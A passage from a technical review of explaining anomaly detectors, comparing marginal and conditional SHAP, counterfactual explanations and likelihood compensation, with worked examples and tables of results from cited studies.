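In a follow-up, *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, Fang and Blum (2026) assumed that the statistical behaviour of the anomalies is also known, and defined $v(S)$ as the log of how many times more likely the readings are under an anomaly than under normal operation. They proved that if the sensors are independent, the Shapley value and the single sensor's own score lead to the same decisions, so computing the other terms is unnecessary. For two very strongly correlated Gaussian sensors with a constant error added to one of them, the Shapley test did better than the single-sensor test when the correlation was positive and worse when it was negative. Shapley values therefore do not always find faulty sensors better than simpler scores do, even with ideal classifiers.

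### Marginal or conditional?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but computed marginal ones, which they justified as an approximation for independent features. Other researchers then tried to approximate the conditional expectations more closely. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) objected that the marginal expectations were the correct choice and that these attempts to improve on them introduced an error.

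Their argument distinguishes a feature of the real object from the number that someone feeds into the model. The real features may influence each other, but the model's output depends only on the numbers it receives. To find out what one input does, one should set it to a chosen value and leave the others as they would normally be. Setting an input this way breaks its link to the others, so they keep their usual joint distribution. The average output is then exactly the marginal expectation:

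$$\mathbb{E}[e(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[e(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

Here $do$ means an intervention on the detector's inputs, which is why the SHAP literature often calls marginal values "interventional" and conditional ones "observational".

Conditional values fail a basic test of this kind. Suppose a detector's score is $x^2$, so it ignores $Y$. At $(3,4)$ the score is 9, which is 8 above the average. Marginal values give $X$ all 8 and $Y$ nothing. Conditional values give $X$ 6.25 and $Y$ 1.75, because learning that $Y$ is 4 makes a high $X$ more likely. An auditor checking whether the detector uses $Y$ would get the wrong answer from them. The exact minimum gives $Y$ nothing, although Takeishi and Kawahara's averaging shortcut can give an unused feature some credit when there are at least three features.

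This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model did not use seven of the ten features, but conditional values gave all seven some credit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a 2022 review, has a starker example in which a feature that a linear model doesn't use receives as much credit as one it uses.

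In experiments with linear functions, Janzing and colleagues also found that marginal values came much closer to the correct attributions. But they defined the correct attribution as the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal value for a linear function. They therefore assumed the answer to the disputed question. Their argument about inputs is much stronger evidence than these results.

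Supporters of conditional values ask instead how much knowing a feature's value changes the expected score. If $Y$ is correlated with $X$, learning $Y$ is informative whether or not the detector uses it. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The disagreement continues. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard and does not consider marginal ones.

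A common compromise is to choose between marginal and conditional values according to the purpose of the explanation, as *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives two examples. A loan applicant who wants to know which inputs directly raise the chance of approval needs marginal values. A researcher looking for genes connected with a blood cancer may prefer conditional values, because a model can ignore a relevant gene if another carries the same information.

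Rozenfeld rejects this compromise. He shows that, for two features, the conditional values are the average of two answers, one calculated as if the first feature influences the second and the other as if the second influences the first. He concludes that conditional values treat correlation as causation and are fundamentally unsound. This is right if someone reads the values as effects. It doesn't refute them as measures of how knowing a feature's value changes the score we should expect, because we can predict from a correlation without knowing its causal direction.

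The stronger practical objection to conditional values is that they are hard to estimate for anomalies. Estimating them requires knowing how the other features are distributed given an extreme value, and there may be hardly any rows with such a value. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if one averages only over training rows that match exactly, and each of a point's values occurs nowhere else in the data, every feature gets the same credit. For $(3,4)$ each feature would get 4, as it would for any other such point with a score of 10. Accepting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how near the matches have to be.

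Exact conditional values are available for some simple detectors. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) derives them for principal component analysis, which compresses data along straight lines, much like the linear autoencoder described earlier. The derivation relies on treating the data as Gaussian.

TreeSHAP, as described for isolation forests, uses neither definition consistently. In the small tree that cuts first on $X$ and then on $Y$, when $Y$ is unknown it uses the proportions among rows with a high $X$, which is a conditional choice, but when $X$ is unknown it uses the proportions among all rows, even if $Y$ is known to be high. A tree that cut on $Y$ first would treat the two features the other way round. Newer versions of the software can use a background set instead, so an analyst comparing two SHAP reports on the same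 forest should check which option produced each.

For an anomaly score, the choice depends mainly on what the explanation is for. Marginal values suit auditing the detector, because they assign zero to inputs it doesn't use. The minimum or a background set of nearby rows is probably better for finding readings that don't fit the rest of the row, because both avoid most of the artificial mismatches.

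### What "interventional" SHAP intervenes on

The intervention in marginal SHAP is a change to the detector's inputs inside the computer. Janzing and colleagues state that their argument concerns the detector's inputs and output and requires no knowledge of how the real features influence each other. This makes the argument widely applicable, but readers can easily take "interventional" to mean an intervention on the real features.

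In the running example, $X$ influences $Y$. If an engineer sets the real $X$ to 3, $Y$ also averages 3, and the detector's average score is 10. If an analyst types 3 into the detector's $X$ field and takes $Y$ from unrelated rows, the average score is 20. SHAP uses the 20, which correctly describes the causal effect of setting the detector's input but not of setting $X$ in the plant.

For $Y$, the real and simulated interventions agree. Forcing the real $Y$ to 4 leaves $X$ unchanged, so the average score is 18 in both cases. This agreement depends on the arrow running from $X$ to $Y$. If it ran the other way, with the same means, variances and correlation, the detector and all its SHAP values would be unchanged, but the two interventions would agree for $X$ and differ for $Y$.

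## How do counterfactual explanations show what normal would have looked like?

A counterfactual method searches for new feature values that would not have raised the alarm, so its results depend on what the search minimises. SHAP instead fills in features by a rule the analyst chooses beforehand.

### Searching for the nearest normal input

Amico, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *DCFO*, state the basic problem. Given an anomaly $x$ and an alarm threshold $t$, find the changed point $x'$ that solves

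$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad e(x')\le t,$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance. In practice, many methods minimise a weighted sum instead, as Schlegel and Seidl (2026) explain in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, a survey of counterfactuals for time series. With the usual extra terms, the sum looks roughly like this:

$$\max(0,\,e(x')-t)+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,(\text{features changed})+\lambda_3\,(\text{implausibility}).$$

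The first term is zero once the counterfactual no longer triggers the alarm, which makes it valid. The other terms keep it close to the original, sparse (few features change) and plausible (it looks like real normal data). The weights $\lambda$ matter because these aims conflict.

In the running example, the alarm at $(3,4)$ clears if $X$ falls from 3 to about 2.78, if $Y$ falls from 4 to about 3.46, or if both fall slightly.

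| What the search minimises | New $X$ | New $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $X$, with $Y$ fixed | 2.78 | 4 |
| Change in $Y$, with $X$ fixed | 3 | 3.46 |
| Straight-line distance | 2.84 | 3.91 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.88 | 3.84 |

Minimising the sum of the absolute changes gives the first row again. But if a unit change in $X$ is weighted more than about 2.4 times as heavily as a unit change in $Y$, changing only $Y$ gives a smaller weighted sum than changing only $X$. The detector is the same in every case, so it doesn't determine which answer is best.

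All four points score 9.21, the threshold, so they are still more unusual than 99% of normal data. They show the edge of normal rather than a typical normal point. Lowering $X$ alone can't bring the score below 8, so both features have to change to reach the average score of 2. The nearest point with that score, by Mahalanobis distance, is about $(1.34,\,1.79)$.

### Why are anomalies harder than loan refusals?

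An anomaly may have several kinds of normal to return to, whereas someone who was refused a loan wants only approval. Der, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *PUPAE*, found that experts in many fields describe anomalies in the form "would be like A, except for corruption B". Naming A shows which kind of normal the anomaly resembles. If a day's readings would match Monday 25 December without a spike, the day resembled a holiday, whereas a match with Monday 4 December would suggest an ordinary working day.

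Their method therefore tries a few kinds of change, such as stretching, smoothing or ignoring part of a series, and reports both the change and the normal segment it leads to. In one recording of insect feeding, an anomaly closely matched a normal pattern after the program stretched it by 9%. The method compares the anomaly with the training data without using the detector's score, so it explains what is unusual about the data rather than why the detector flagged it.

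Another difficulty is that a counterfactual's validity depends on the detector's score, which can be wrong. The small linear autoencoder described earlier perfectly reconstructs any point on its line, however far out the point is. Suppose its threshold is set so that 1% of normal points raise an alarm. The point $(10,12)$ then raises an alarm, but $(10,\,13.2)$ doesn't, even though its $X$ is ten standard deviations from the mean. A search could return $(10,\,13.2)$ as a normal version of $(10,12)$, and a distance term would not prevent this because the two points are close together.

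Nonlinear autoencoders can also reconstruct points far from all the training data without error, as *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) gives the same warning about expressive autoencoders. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) argues that the network should learn the distribution of normal data instead of only minimising its reconstruction error. Learning this distribution would help the counterfactuals as well as the detector.

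Counterfactuals are also hard to find for some scores. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Its score can jump when a small move changes which points are the nearest neighbours, so following the gradient fails. Amico and colleagues divide the space into regions where the relevant neighbours stay the same. The score is smooth within each region, and their program computes only the regions the search visits. On 50 datasets, it found closer counterfactuals than competing methods and produced valid ones more often.

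### Changing only a few sensors

A counterfactual search that can change every sensor's readings often spreads small changes over all of them, so a mechanic learns little from the result. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025) first select the signals whose reconstruction error stays high for most of the time window. They then use gradient descent to lower the anomaly score by changing only those signals.

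The method was tested on eight signals from a water-pump test rig and 11 from a truck, and compared with a search over all signals and with using the autoencoder's copy as the counterfactual. The average change is measured on a scale where each signal's training data run from 0 to 1.

| Data | Method | Valid | Signals changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Autoencoder's copy | 100% | 100% | 0.246 |
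| Pump | Search, all signals | 72% | 100% | 0.214 |
| Pump | Search, selected signals | 67% | 16% | 0.150 |
| Truck | Autoencoder's copy | 100% | 100% | 0.140 |
| Truck | Search, all signals | 93% | 99% | 0.200 |
| Truck | Search, selected signals | 99% | 17% | 0.156 |

Changing only the selected signals was enough to clear nearly every truck alarm. The search over all signals did worse on the trucks, even though it could have found the same solutions. This is probably because only that search had a distance term, which pulls the result back towards the anomaly. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of selecting signals.

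In one type of truck anomaly, one signal went flat while another kept moving, though the two normally had a correlation of 0.99. The counterfactuals restored the correlation to 0.93. The researchers needed their knowledge of the truck to conclude that the sensor was broken.

In the pump results, 1,573 of the detector's 4,361 alarms were false. The method found valid counterfactuals for 68% of the false alarms and 68% of the real ones, so finding a counterfactual is not evidence that an alarm is real.

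Srinivasan and colleagues write that the autoencoder's reconstruction will always have the highest possible validity, because it resembles the training data. *Counterfactual Explanation for Anomaly Detection using Graph Neural Network* (Shi, Srinivasan and Pashami, 2025) later found otherwise in tests on two water systems, using two neural detectors that learn which sensors are related. On the larger system, WADI, using a detector's own reconstruction as the counterfactual cleared only 0.2% of alarms for one detector and 9% for the other. A linear autoencoder reproduces its own output exactly, but a more complicated network may reconstruct its own output badly.

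Shi and colleagues' method picks the two sensors with the highest anomaly scores and adds one related sensor. On SWaT, a water treatment testbed with 51 sensors, it cleared 97% of alarms while changing about 5% of the sensors. On WADI, with 128 sensors, it cleared only 57%. On SWaT, changing one sensor cleared 42% of alarms and changing two cleared 97%. The third sensor added less than one percentage point, although the researchers credit the learned relations with improving how it was chosen.

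No method can always find a sparse counterfactual, because some points have none. At $(3.3,\,4.4)$, as shown earlier, changing only one feature cannot clear the alarm, so every valid counterfactual changes both.

### Offering several answers

Since there are usually several valid counterfactuals, a method can present a set of them. Sulem, Donini and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, change the last ten time steps of a series and leave the preceding context alone. For a single signal $w$ with changed version $w'$, they minimise, apart from scaling constants,

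$$\max(0,f(w')-c)+\lambda_1\sum_t|w'_t-w_t|+\lambda_2\lVert w'-w\rVert+\lambda_T\sum_t|w'_{t+1}-w'_t|.$$

Here $f$ is the anomaly score and $c$ is its target, set to zero. The two middle terms keep the change small, and the last penalises jumps, on the assumption that normal series are smoother than anomalous ones. Gradient descent starts from the anomaly and takes 1,000 steps. The program saves every version that the detector scores as normal and keeps up to 100 of them, evenly spaced.

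This formula has no term that favors diverse versions. All the versions lie on one search path, so they may differ more in the size of the change than in the kind of change.

The researchers also tried a variant that can only blur the anomalous values with their neighbours, and another that ignores the anomaly, forecasts many possible continuations of the context, and keeps those the detector scores as normal. A naive baseline blends the anomaly with a flat line at the last value before it.

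They tested all four on the neural detectors NCAD, which compares a window with its context, and USAD, which is an autoencoder. The table shows the results for 29 series of performance indicators from internet companies. Distance is how far the counterfactual is from the original anomaly, and implausibility is how far it is from a typical forecast.

| Method | Failures, NCAD | Distance, NCAD | Implausibility, NCAD | Failures, USAD | Distance, USAD | Implausibility, USAD |
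|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free changes | 19.6% | 3.1 | 15.3 | 3.5% | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Blurring | 3.9% | 5.9 | 2.2 | 5.0% | 25.2 | 9.4 |
| Forecasts | 6.0% | 32.1 | 0.2 | 6.8% | 38.6 | 0.3 |
| Naive blend | 53.4% | 11.8 | 2.9 | 45.4% | 31.9 | 2.8 |

Free changes stay closest to the anomaly. Forecasts look most normal but are six to ten times as far away, and the implausibility measure favors them because the same forecasting model defines it. The failure rates aren't fully comparable either. For the first two methods, a failure means the search found no counterfactual for an anomaly. For the other two, it means the detector rejected one of many samples, so a 45% failure rate could still leave most anomalies with dozens of valid counterfactuals.

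Using server data with 38 measurements per machine, Sulem and colleagues generated counterfactuals with a penalty for changing many measurements. With the USAD detector, the penalized versions found a counterfactual for every anomaly, and 61% to 68% of the measurements they changed were anomalous. However, they changed only 7% to 28% of the anomalous measurements, so a counterfactual can bring the score back to normal while leaving most of the anomalous measurements unchanged. With the NCAD detector, at most 22% of the changed measurements were anomalous.

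### Using a generator to keep the result realistic

For images, searching for a counterfactual by changing individual pixels can produce static noise that the detector scores as normal. A generative model trained on normal images makes this less likely. *AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to create an image.

They first require that the detector's score split into one part per feature, plus an optional overall term. Reconstruction error does, and so does the squared Mahalanobis distance with its exact contributions. Features with unusually large parts form the anomalous region. A good repair should then have four properties:

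1. The total score falls.
2. The rest of the input stays almost the same.
3. The score of the anomalous region falls.
4. The score of the rest rises by no more than a set tolerance.

The fourth property is harder to satisfy when features are correlated. At $(3,4)$, the exact contributions are 6 for $X$ and 4 for $Y$. Lowering $X$ to 2.78 clears the alarm and reduces $X$'s contribution to 4.3, but raises $Y$'s contribution to 4.9 because a $Y$ of 4 fits less well with a lower $X$. This repair would fail the fourth property if the tolerance were below 0.9.

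At each step of the repair, the diffusion model removes some noise, and a small gradient step nudges the image towards the four properties. The program then overwrites the normal region with the original pixels, with noise added to match that step. Ji and colleagues point out that this encourages the properties but doesn't guarantee them.

They compared this with an unguided diffusion model on photographs of manufactured parts and on sensor data from three industrial testbeds. Overall, the detectors scored 99% of the guided repairs as normal. The gain was largest on the sensor data, where 95% of guided repairs scored as normal, compared with 3% of unguided ones. On the photographs, most categories already reached 100% without guidance, but the unguided repairs changed much more than the defect. One reversed a circuit board, and another removed its printed label. Guidance reduced changes outside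 the defect by about 97%, though much of this reduction probably came from pasting the original pixels back in.

Results on sensor data were less consistent. With a detector based on GPT-2, the guided repairs changed the normal region about 34% more than the unguided ones.

AR-Pro assumes that the anomaly is confined to part of the input. This suits a scratch on a screw but not a photograph of the wrong kind of animal. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, train a generator to change the whole image. It receives an image, a target score and the number of a "concept", and it produces a version with roughly that score. The training combines several aims:

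- A second network tries to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic results.
- The detector's score for the new image has to match the target.
- The generator must leave an image alone if it already has the target score, and it must be able to reverse its own changes. Both requirements discourage unnecessary changes.
- A classifier has to be able to tell which concept produced each image, so that different concepts lead to different changes.

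In one test, the normal images were cyan digits of any kind and 1s of any colour. For a detector trained to separate normal images from unrelated ones, the generator turned an anomalous digit into a 1 of the same colour under one concept and into a cyan version of the same digit under the other. The generator produced these changes, the two smallest that would make the digit normal, without being given them in advance.

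The researchers measured validity by the AUC of the detector's score in separating real normal images from counterfactuals. The ideal is 0.5, where the score can't tell them apart. To measure realism, they used a standard distance between sets of images and divided the counterfactuals' distance from normal images by the original anomalies' distance from normal images. At 100%, the counterfactuals are as far from normal images as the anomalies were. The table shows results for the classifier just described and for a hypersphere detector, which learns to map normal images close to a central point.

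| Images | Classifier, AUC | Classifier, distance | Hypersphere, AUC | Hypersphere, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.56 | 56% | 0.56 | 95% |
| Grey digits | 0.72 | 43% | 0.81 | 68% |
| Traffic signs | 0.50 | 110% | 0.49 | 95% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.48 | 116% | 0.50 | 300% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 0.69 | 85% | 0.68 | 85% |

The two measures can give opposite results. On CIFAR-10, the generator produced counterfactuals that the hypersphere detector scored as normal, yet they were three times as far from real normal images as the anomalies had been. With grey digits, the counterfactuals were fairly realistic, but the detector still scored many of them as unusual, perhaps because the generator had to produce two distinct versions of one simple digit.

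Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Reimagining Anomalies*, also retrained the detectors with counterfactuals in place of normal images. They conclude that the counterfactuals are viable as normal training data. The classifier's results support this for traffic signs, where its AUC fell only from 0.94 to 0.90. On CIFAR-10 its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.59, not far above guessing, so those counterfactuals had lost most of what distinguishes a normal photograph.

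Plausibility therefore needs a check that doesn't use the detector under examination. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) measures plausibility with several anomaly detectors, which are independent of the classifiers it explains. Checking counterfactuals for an anomaly detector in the same way would require a second detector with different weaknesses.

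### What does a counterfactual add to an attribution?

Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual shows which way to move a feature and how far. For $(3,4)$, the contributions of 6 and 4 don't show that lowering $Y$ by 0.54 would clear the alarm. Lowering it by 0.40, the amount estimated from LIME's slopes, would leave the score at 9.37, still over the threshold. A counterfactual method runs the detector on its answer, so it can confirm that the alarm clears. Likelihood compensation has elements of both approaches, since its attribution for each feature is the change needed in that feature.

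Counterfactuals can also show properties that have no location, such as colour. Sulem and colleagues object that attributions for time series often just highlight the anomalous stretch, which the user already knows about. Liznerski and colleagues give an example with images in which red digits and 1s of any colour were normal. A heatmap for a green 7 marked the horizontal bar that distinguishes it from a 1, but couldn't show that the colour was also wrong. One of the two counterfactuals removed the bar, and the other turned the 7 red. The heatmap came from FCDD, a detector with built-in heatmaps, so the heatmap and the counterfactuals may describe different detectors. Even so, a heatmap can't easily show that a digit should be red instead of green.

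A counterfactual leaves out any feature it didn't need to change. Lowering $X$ to 2.78 clears the alarm without changing $Y$, although $Y$ contributed 4 of the 10 points. A reader who sees only that counterfactual might conclude that $Y$ was normal, when it was 2.8 standard deviations above its mean. A set of counterfactuals reduces this risk but takes longer to read than two numbers.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

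In all these methods, a counterfactual is a changed input to a model. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) identifies five fundamentally different types of counterfactual explanation, some of which explain a single decision and others a model's overall behaviour.

A causal counterfactual describes what would have happened in the world. Computing one requires a structural causal model and three steps: inferring the noise from what was observed, setting the chosen variable to its new value, and recalculating everything downstream. For $(3,4)$, the noise was 1, so if $X$ had been 2.78, $Y$ would have been 3.78. The detector's counterfactual instead keeps $Y$ at 4 and gives the score of $(2.78,\,4)$.

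In one attack in the SWaT data, the attackers set a flow reading to zero, which caused a pump to switch off. Shi and colleagues' counterfactual raises both the flow reading and the pump's status to make the input look normal. Causally, changing the flow reading alone would have been enough, because without the false reading the pump would have kept running. Shi and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals can give a clue to the root cause, and here the root cause was one of the two variables. But the counterfactual does not show which variable affected the other, so identifying the cause requires knowledge of the plant.

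A counterfactual explanation is easy to mistake for a recommendation. Sulem and colleagues write that users want to know what to change in the input data to keep the anomaly from happening again. Schlegel and Seidl note that people use counterfactuals both as explanations and as recommendations, and that recommendations have to meet extra requirements. The detector's score can't show whether a suggested change would work in practice, because that is a causal question.

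## Do LIME and SHAP explain the deviation, or only the model?

In the detectors described so far, every value that could be abnormal was an input to the detector. Many monitoring systems work differently. A model $f$ predicts an outcome from some inputs, such as a building's electricity use from the weather, the hour and the day of the week. The system raises an alarm when the observed outcome $y$ is far from the prediction $f(x)$. If prediction errors are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the anomaly score is, apart from a constant,

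$$\frac{(y-f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The user wants to know which inputs are responsible for the gap between the prediction $f(x)$ and the observed value $y$. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, prove that LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients cannot identify these inputs, even when applied to $f(x)-y$ instead of $f(x)$, because the attributions are the same whatever the value of $y$. Idé and Abe call such methods "deviation-agnostic".

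### Why the outcome drops out

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method moves in a straight line from a baseline $x^0$ to the point $x$ and averages the model's slope along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

The contributions add up to $f(x)-f(x^0)$. In the running example, the contributions to the squared Mahalanobis distance are 6 and 4 with the mean as the baseline, the same as in the exact decomposition. Averaging over normal rows as baselines gives 5 and 3, the marginal Shapley values. Idé and Abe prove that the averaged contributions match the Shapley values up to second-order terms, so the two agree exactly for any quadratic score.

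Now subtract $y$ from $f$. The observed outcome stays fixed while the method varies the inputs, so it has no effect on any of the three methods:

- Integrated gradients use only slopes, and $f-y$ has the same slopes as $f$.
- Shapley values use differences $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, and subtracting $y$ lowers both terms equally.
- LIME fits a line with an intercept, which absorbs $y$ and leaves the coefficients unchanged.

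The model $f=x_1+2x_2$ predicts 3 at the point $(1,1)$. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. They are the same whether the observed $y$ is 3, which matches the prediction, or 10, which is far above it.

In the running example, the best prediction of $Y$ from $X$ is $f(x)=x$. The outcome is one standard deviation from its prediction at $(3,4)$, which is ordinary, and three standard deviations away at $(1.5,-1.5)$. With the mean as the baseline, the SHAP value of $X$ is 3 at the first point and 1.5 at the second, so the ordinary point gets the larger attribution.

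### Explaining the error instead

The theorem covers $f(x)$ and $f(x)-y$, but the anomaly score contains the squared gap, and squaring brings $y$ back in. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and a baseline of zero, the Shapley values of $(f(x)-y)^2$ are

$$\phi_i=w_i\,x_i\,\bigl(f(x)-2y\bigr).$$

In the example they are $(-3,-6)$ for $y=3$ and $(-17,-34)$ for $y=10$. The values are negative because both inputs moved the prediction from the baseline of 0 towards the outcome. For $y=10$ this reduced the squared error from 100 to 49, and none of the remaining 49 is attributed to either input. If $y$ were $-4$, the squared error would also be 49, but the values would be 11 and 22. The outcome changes the size and sign of the attributions, but the second input's attribution is always twice the first's, as it is for $f$ itself.

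A model can be nonlinear and still have this problem. Since $(f-y)^2=f^2-2yf+y^2$, additivity gives

$$\phi_i\bigl[(f-y)^2\bigr]=\phi_i[f^2]-2y\,\phi_i[f].$$

With a single baseline, the two terms on the right are in the same proportion for every feature if the model adds up separate effects, even curved ones. The ranking can depend on $y$ only if the features interact. For example, $f=x_1+2x_2+x_1x_2$ predicts 4 at $(1,1)$. The Shapley values of its squared error are 3.5 and 4.5 for $y=1$, but 0.5 and $-0.5$ for $y=2$, so the order changes. With a background sample, the ranking can depend on $y$ even for a linear model, because fixing a feature at its actual value also removes the variation in its fill-in values. For LIME in a small neighbourhood, $y$ only rescales all the coefficients by the same factor, because the slope of the squared error is $2(f-y)$ times the slope of $f$.

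Lundberg and colleagues had already used SHAP on a model's error in 2019, to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They trained it on one year of data and simulated the next three years of use. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not apparent in the model's overall error, but it sharply changed the contribution of the room-6 feature to that error. Plots of these contributions over time also revealed a real fault in the electronic records that had gone unnoticed. Explaining the error can therefore find problems that explaining the prediction would miss. However, these plots average over many cases, and an analyst with a single alarm has no such trend to look at. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) states that a feature's overall contribution to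 the loss is the average of its contributions for single cases.

*Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues, 2020) compares two predictions for a database query by subtracting the SHAP values of a normal run from those of a slow one. When the runs differed in one system setting, SHAP ranked that setting first 64% of the time on average. TreeInterpreter, which uses the cut-by-cut method described earlier for isolation trees, did so 76% of the time and was about 60 times faster. However, the differences add up to the gap between the two predictions, not the gap between a prediction and the actual result. If a query is slow only because of a failing disk, and none of the model's inputs reflect the disk's condition, both predictions are the same and every difference is zero. The test couldn't reveal this weakness because the changed setting was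 always one of the model's inputs.

### Likelihood compensation

Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, turned the question around. They asked how far the inputs would have to move for the model to predict the outcome that actually occurred. The attribution is the correction $\delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{\bigl(y-f(x+\delta)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\delta_i^2+\nu\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

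The first term is small when the corrected inputs make the observed outcome likely. The second keeps the correction small, and the third sets most of its entries to zero. This is a counterfactual search, except that it holds the outcome fixed and changes only the inputs. It needs no baseline or training data, only the ability to query the model:

1. Estimate $\sigma^2$ from the model's errors on other observations, giving more weight to similar ones.
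2. Start with $\delta$ close to zero, and estimate the slopes of $f$ by querying the model at randomly shifted inputs.
3. Move $\delta$ along the slopes in proportion to the remaining gap. Then pull each entry towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero.
4. Repeat the last two steps until $\delta$ settles. With weak penalties, this happens when the gap has closed or the model is flat.

At $(1.5,-1.5)$ in the running example, the correction without penalties is $-3$, because the model predicts the observed $Y$ when $X$ is $-1.5$. With the penalties that Idé and colleagues used on housing data ($\lambda=0.5$, $\nu=0.1$), the correction shrinks to $-1.93$ and leaves over a third of the gap unexplained.

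For $f=x_1+2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with very weak penalties, the correction is zero if $y=3$, about $(1.4,\,2.8)$ if $y=10$ and about $(-1.4,\,-2.8)$ if $y=-4$. This is an improvement because an outcome that matches the prediction gets no attribution, and the sign shows which way the inputs fail to fit. But the ratio is still 1 to 2. For a linear model without the third term, likelihood compensation equals LIME's coefficients multiplied by a common factor that depends on the gap between outcome and prediction. The outcome therefore changes the correction's size and sign but not how it is divided among the inputs, which depends on the model.

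### Benchmarks

*Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) illustrates the difference with a test function as the model, $f=2\cos(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2)$, which predicts 0 at the point $(½,0)$. An outcome of 0 is therefore normal there, and outcomes of 1 and $-1$ are anomalies in opposite directions. Each cell gives the attributions for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

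| Method | $y=1$ | $y=0$ | $y=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −6.28, 0 | −6.28, 0 | −6.28, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 1) | −0.67, 2.67 | −0.67, 2.67 | −0.67, 2.67 |
| Likelihood compensation | −0.17, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.17, 0 |

The contrast is less stark on real data. In California housing data, the most anomalous district had unusually large households, but household size was almost unrelated to house prices. LIME, SHAP and likelihood compensation all gave household size almost no weight, whereas a z-score singled it out. Likelihood compensation put most weight on median income, which was a little too low for the price of the houses.

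Idé and Abe compared other methods with likelihood compensation on the five most anomalous points in each of three datasets. The table shows how much of the top quarter of features each method shared with likelihood compensation, ignoring signs, and how often the signs matched.

| Dataset | LIME, top features | SHAP, top features | LIME, signs | SHAP, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
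| California housing | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The methods mostly chose the same features but often disagreed about their signs. The disagreement over signs is probably larger than measured, because the measure counts a zero as a match with anything. An analyst who only wants a list of inputs to check would apparently lose little by using LIME or SHAP. Idé and Abe acknowledge that these methods help select important features, so their conclusion that the methods are not viable for anomaly attribution seems too strong. The comparison measures agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody knew which features were responsible.

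Likelihood compensation is much faster to compute than exact Shapley values. On the Boston data, which has 13 inputs, Idé and colleagues needed about an hour on a laptop to calculate exact Shapley values for one district, and several seconds for likelihood compensation.

### The office building in India

Idé and colleagues developed the method for a building-management business. They first interviewed ten professionals, who mainly wanted to know how uncertain a forecast is and to diagnose past anomalies. The researchers then received a month of hourly electricity data for an office building in India and access to a commercial prediction model with 12 inputs for weather and time. They had no training data, so they could not run SHAP.

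The anomaly score was high on October 2 and from October 18 to 20. For each day, the researchers calculated one correction for all 24 hourly readings. Around Thursday, October 19, likelihood compensation highlighted the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday, which suggested that the building had followed its weekend pattern of electricity use. LIME showed little beyond a weekly pattern, and the z-scores mostly followed the weather. Both October 2 and October 19 turned out to be national holidays. The researchers concluded that the equipment was probably fine and that the model lacked a full calendar. The professionals valued this finding, and IBM later included the method in a product.

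"Holiday" was not one of the model's inputs, so the method found the available inputs that best imitated a holiday, and people who knew the calendar inferred the holiday from them. A power cut or a strike that emptied the offices could have produced much the same correction. In *Explaining what went wrong*, a talk about this case, Ide (2024) correctly warns that unknown factors make it impossible to identify the root cause definitively, but states on a later slide that "LC pinpoints the root cause".

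### Adding uncertainty, and reading the corrections

Generative perturbation analysis, the probabilistic version that Idé and Abe proposed in 2023, gives the unknown correction a probability distribution centred on zero. It finds the most probable correction, then varies one input's correction at a time and plots how quickly the probability falls. The input matters for the prediction if the curve has a narrow peak, but if the curve is flat, almost any correction to that input is about equally probable.

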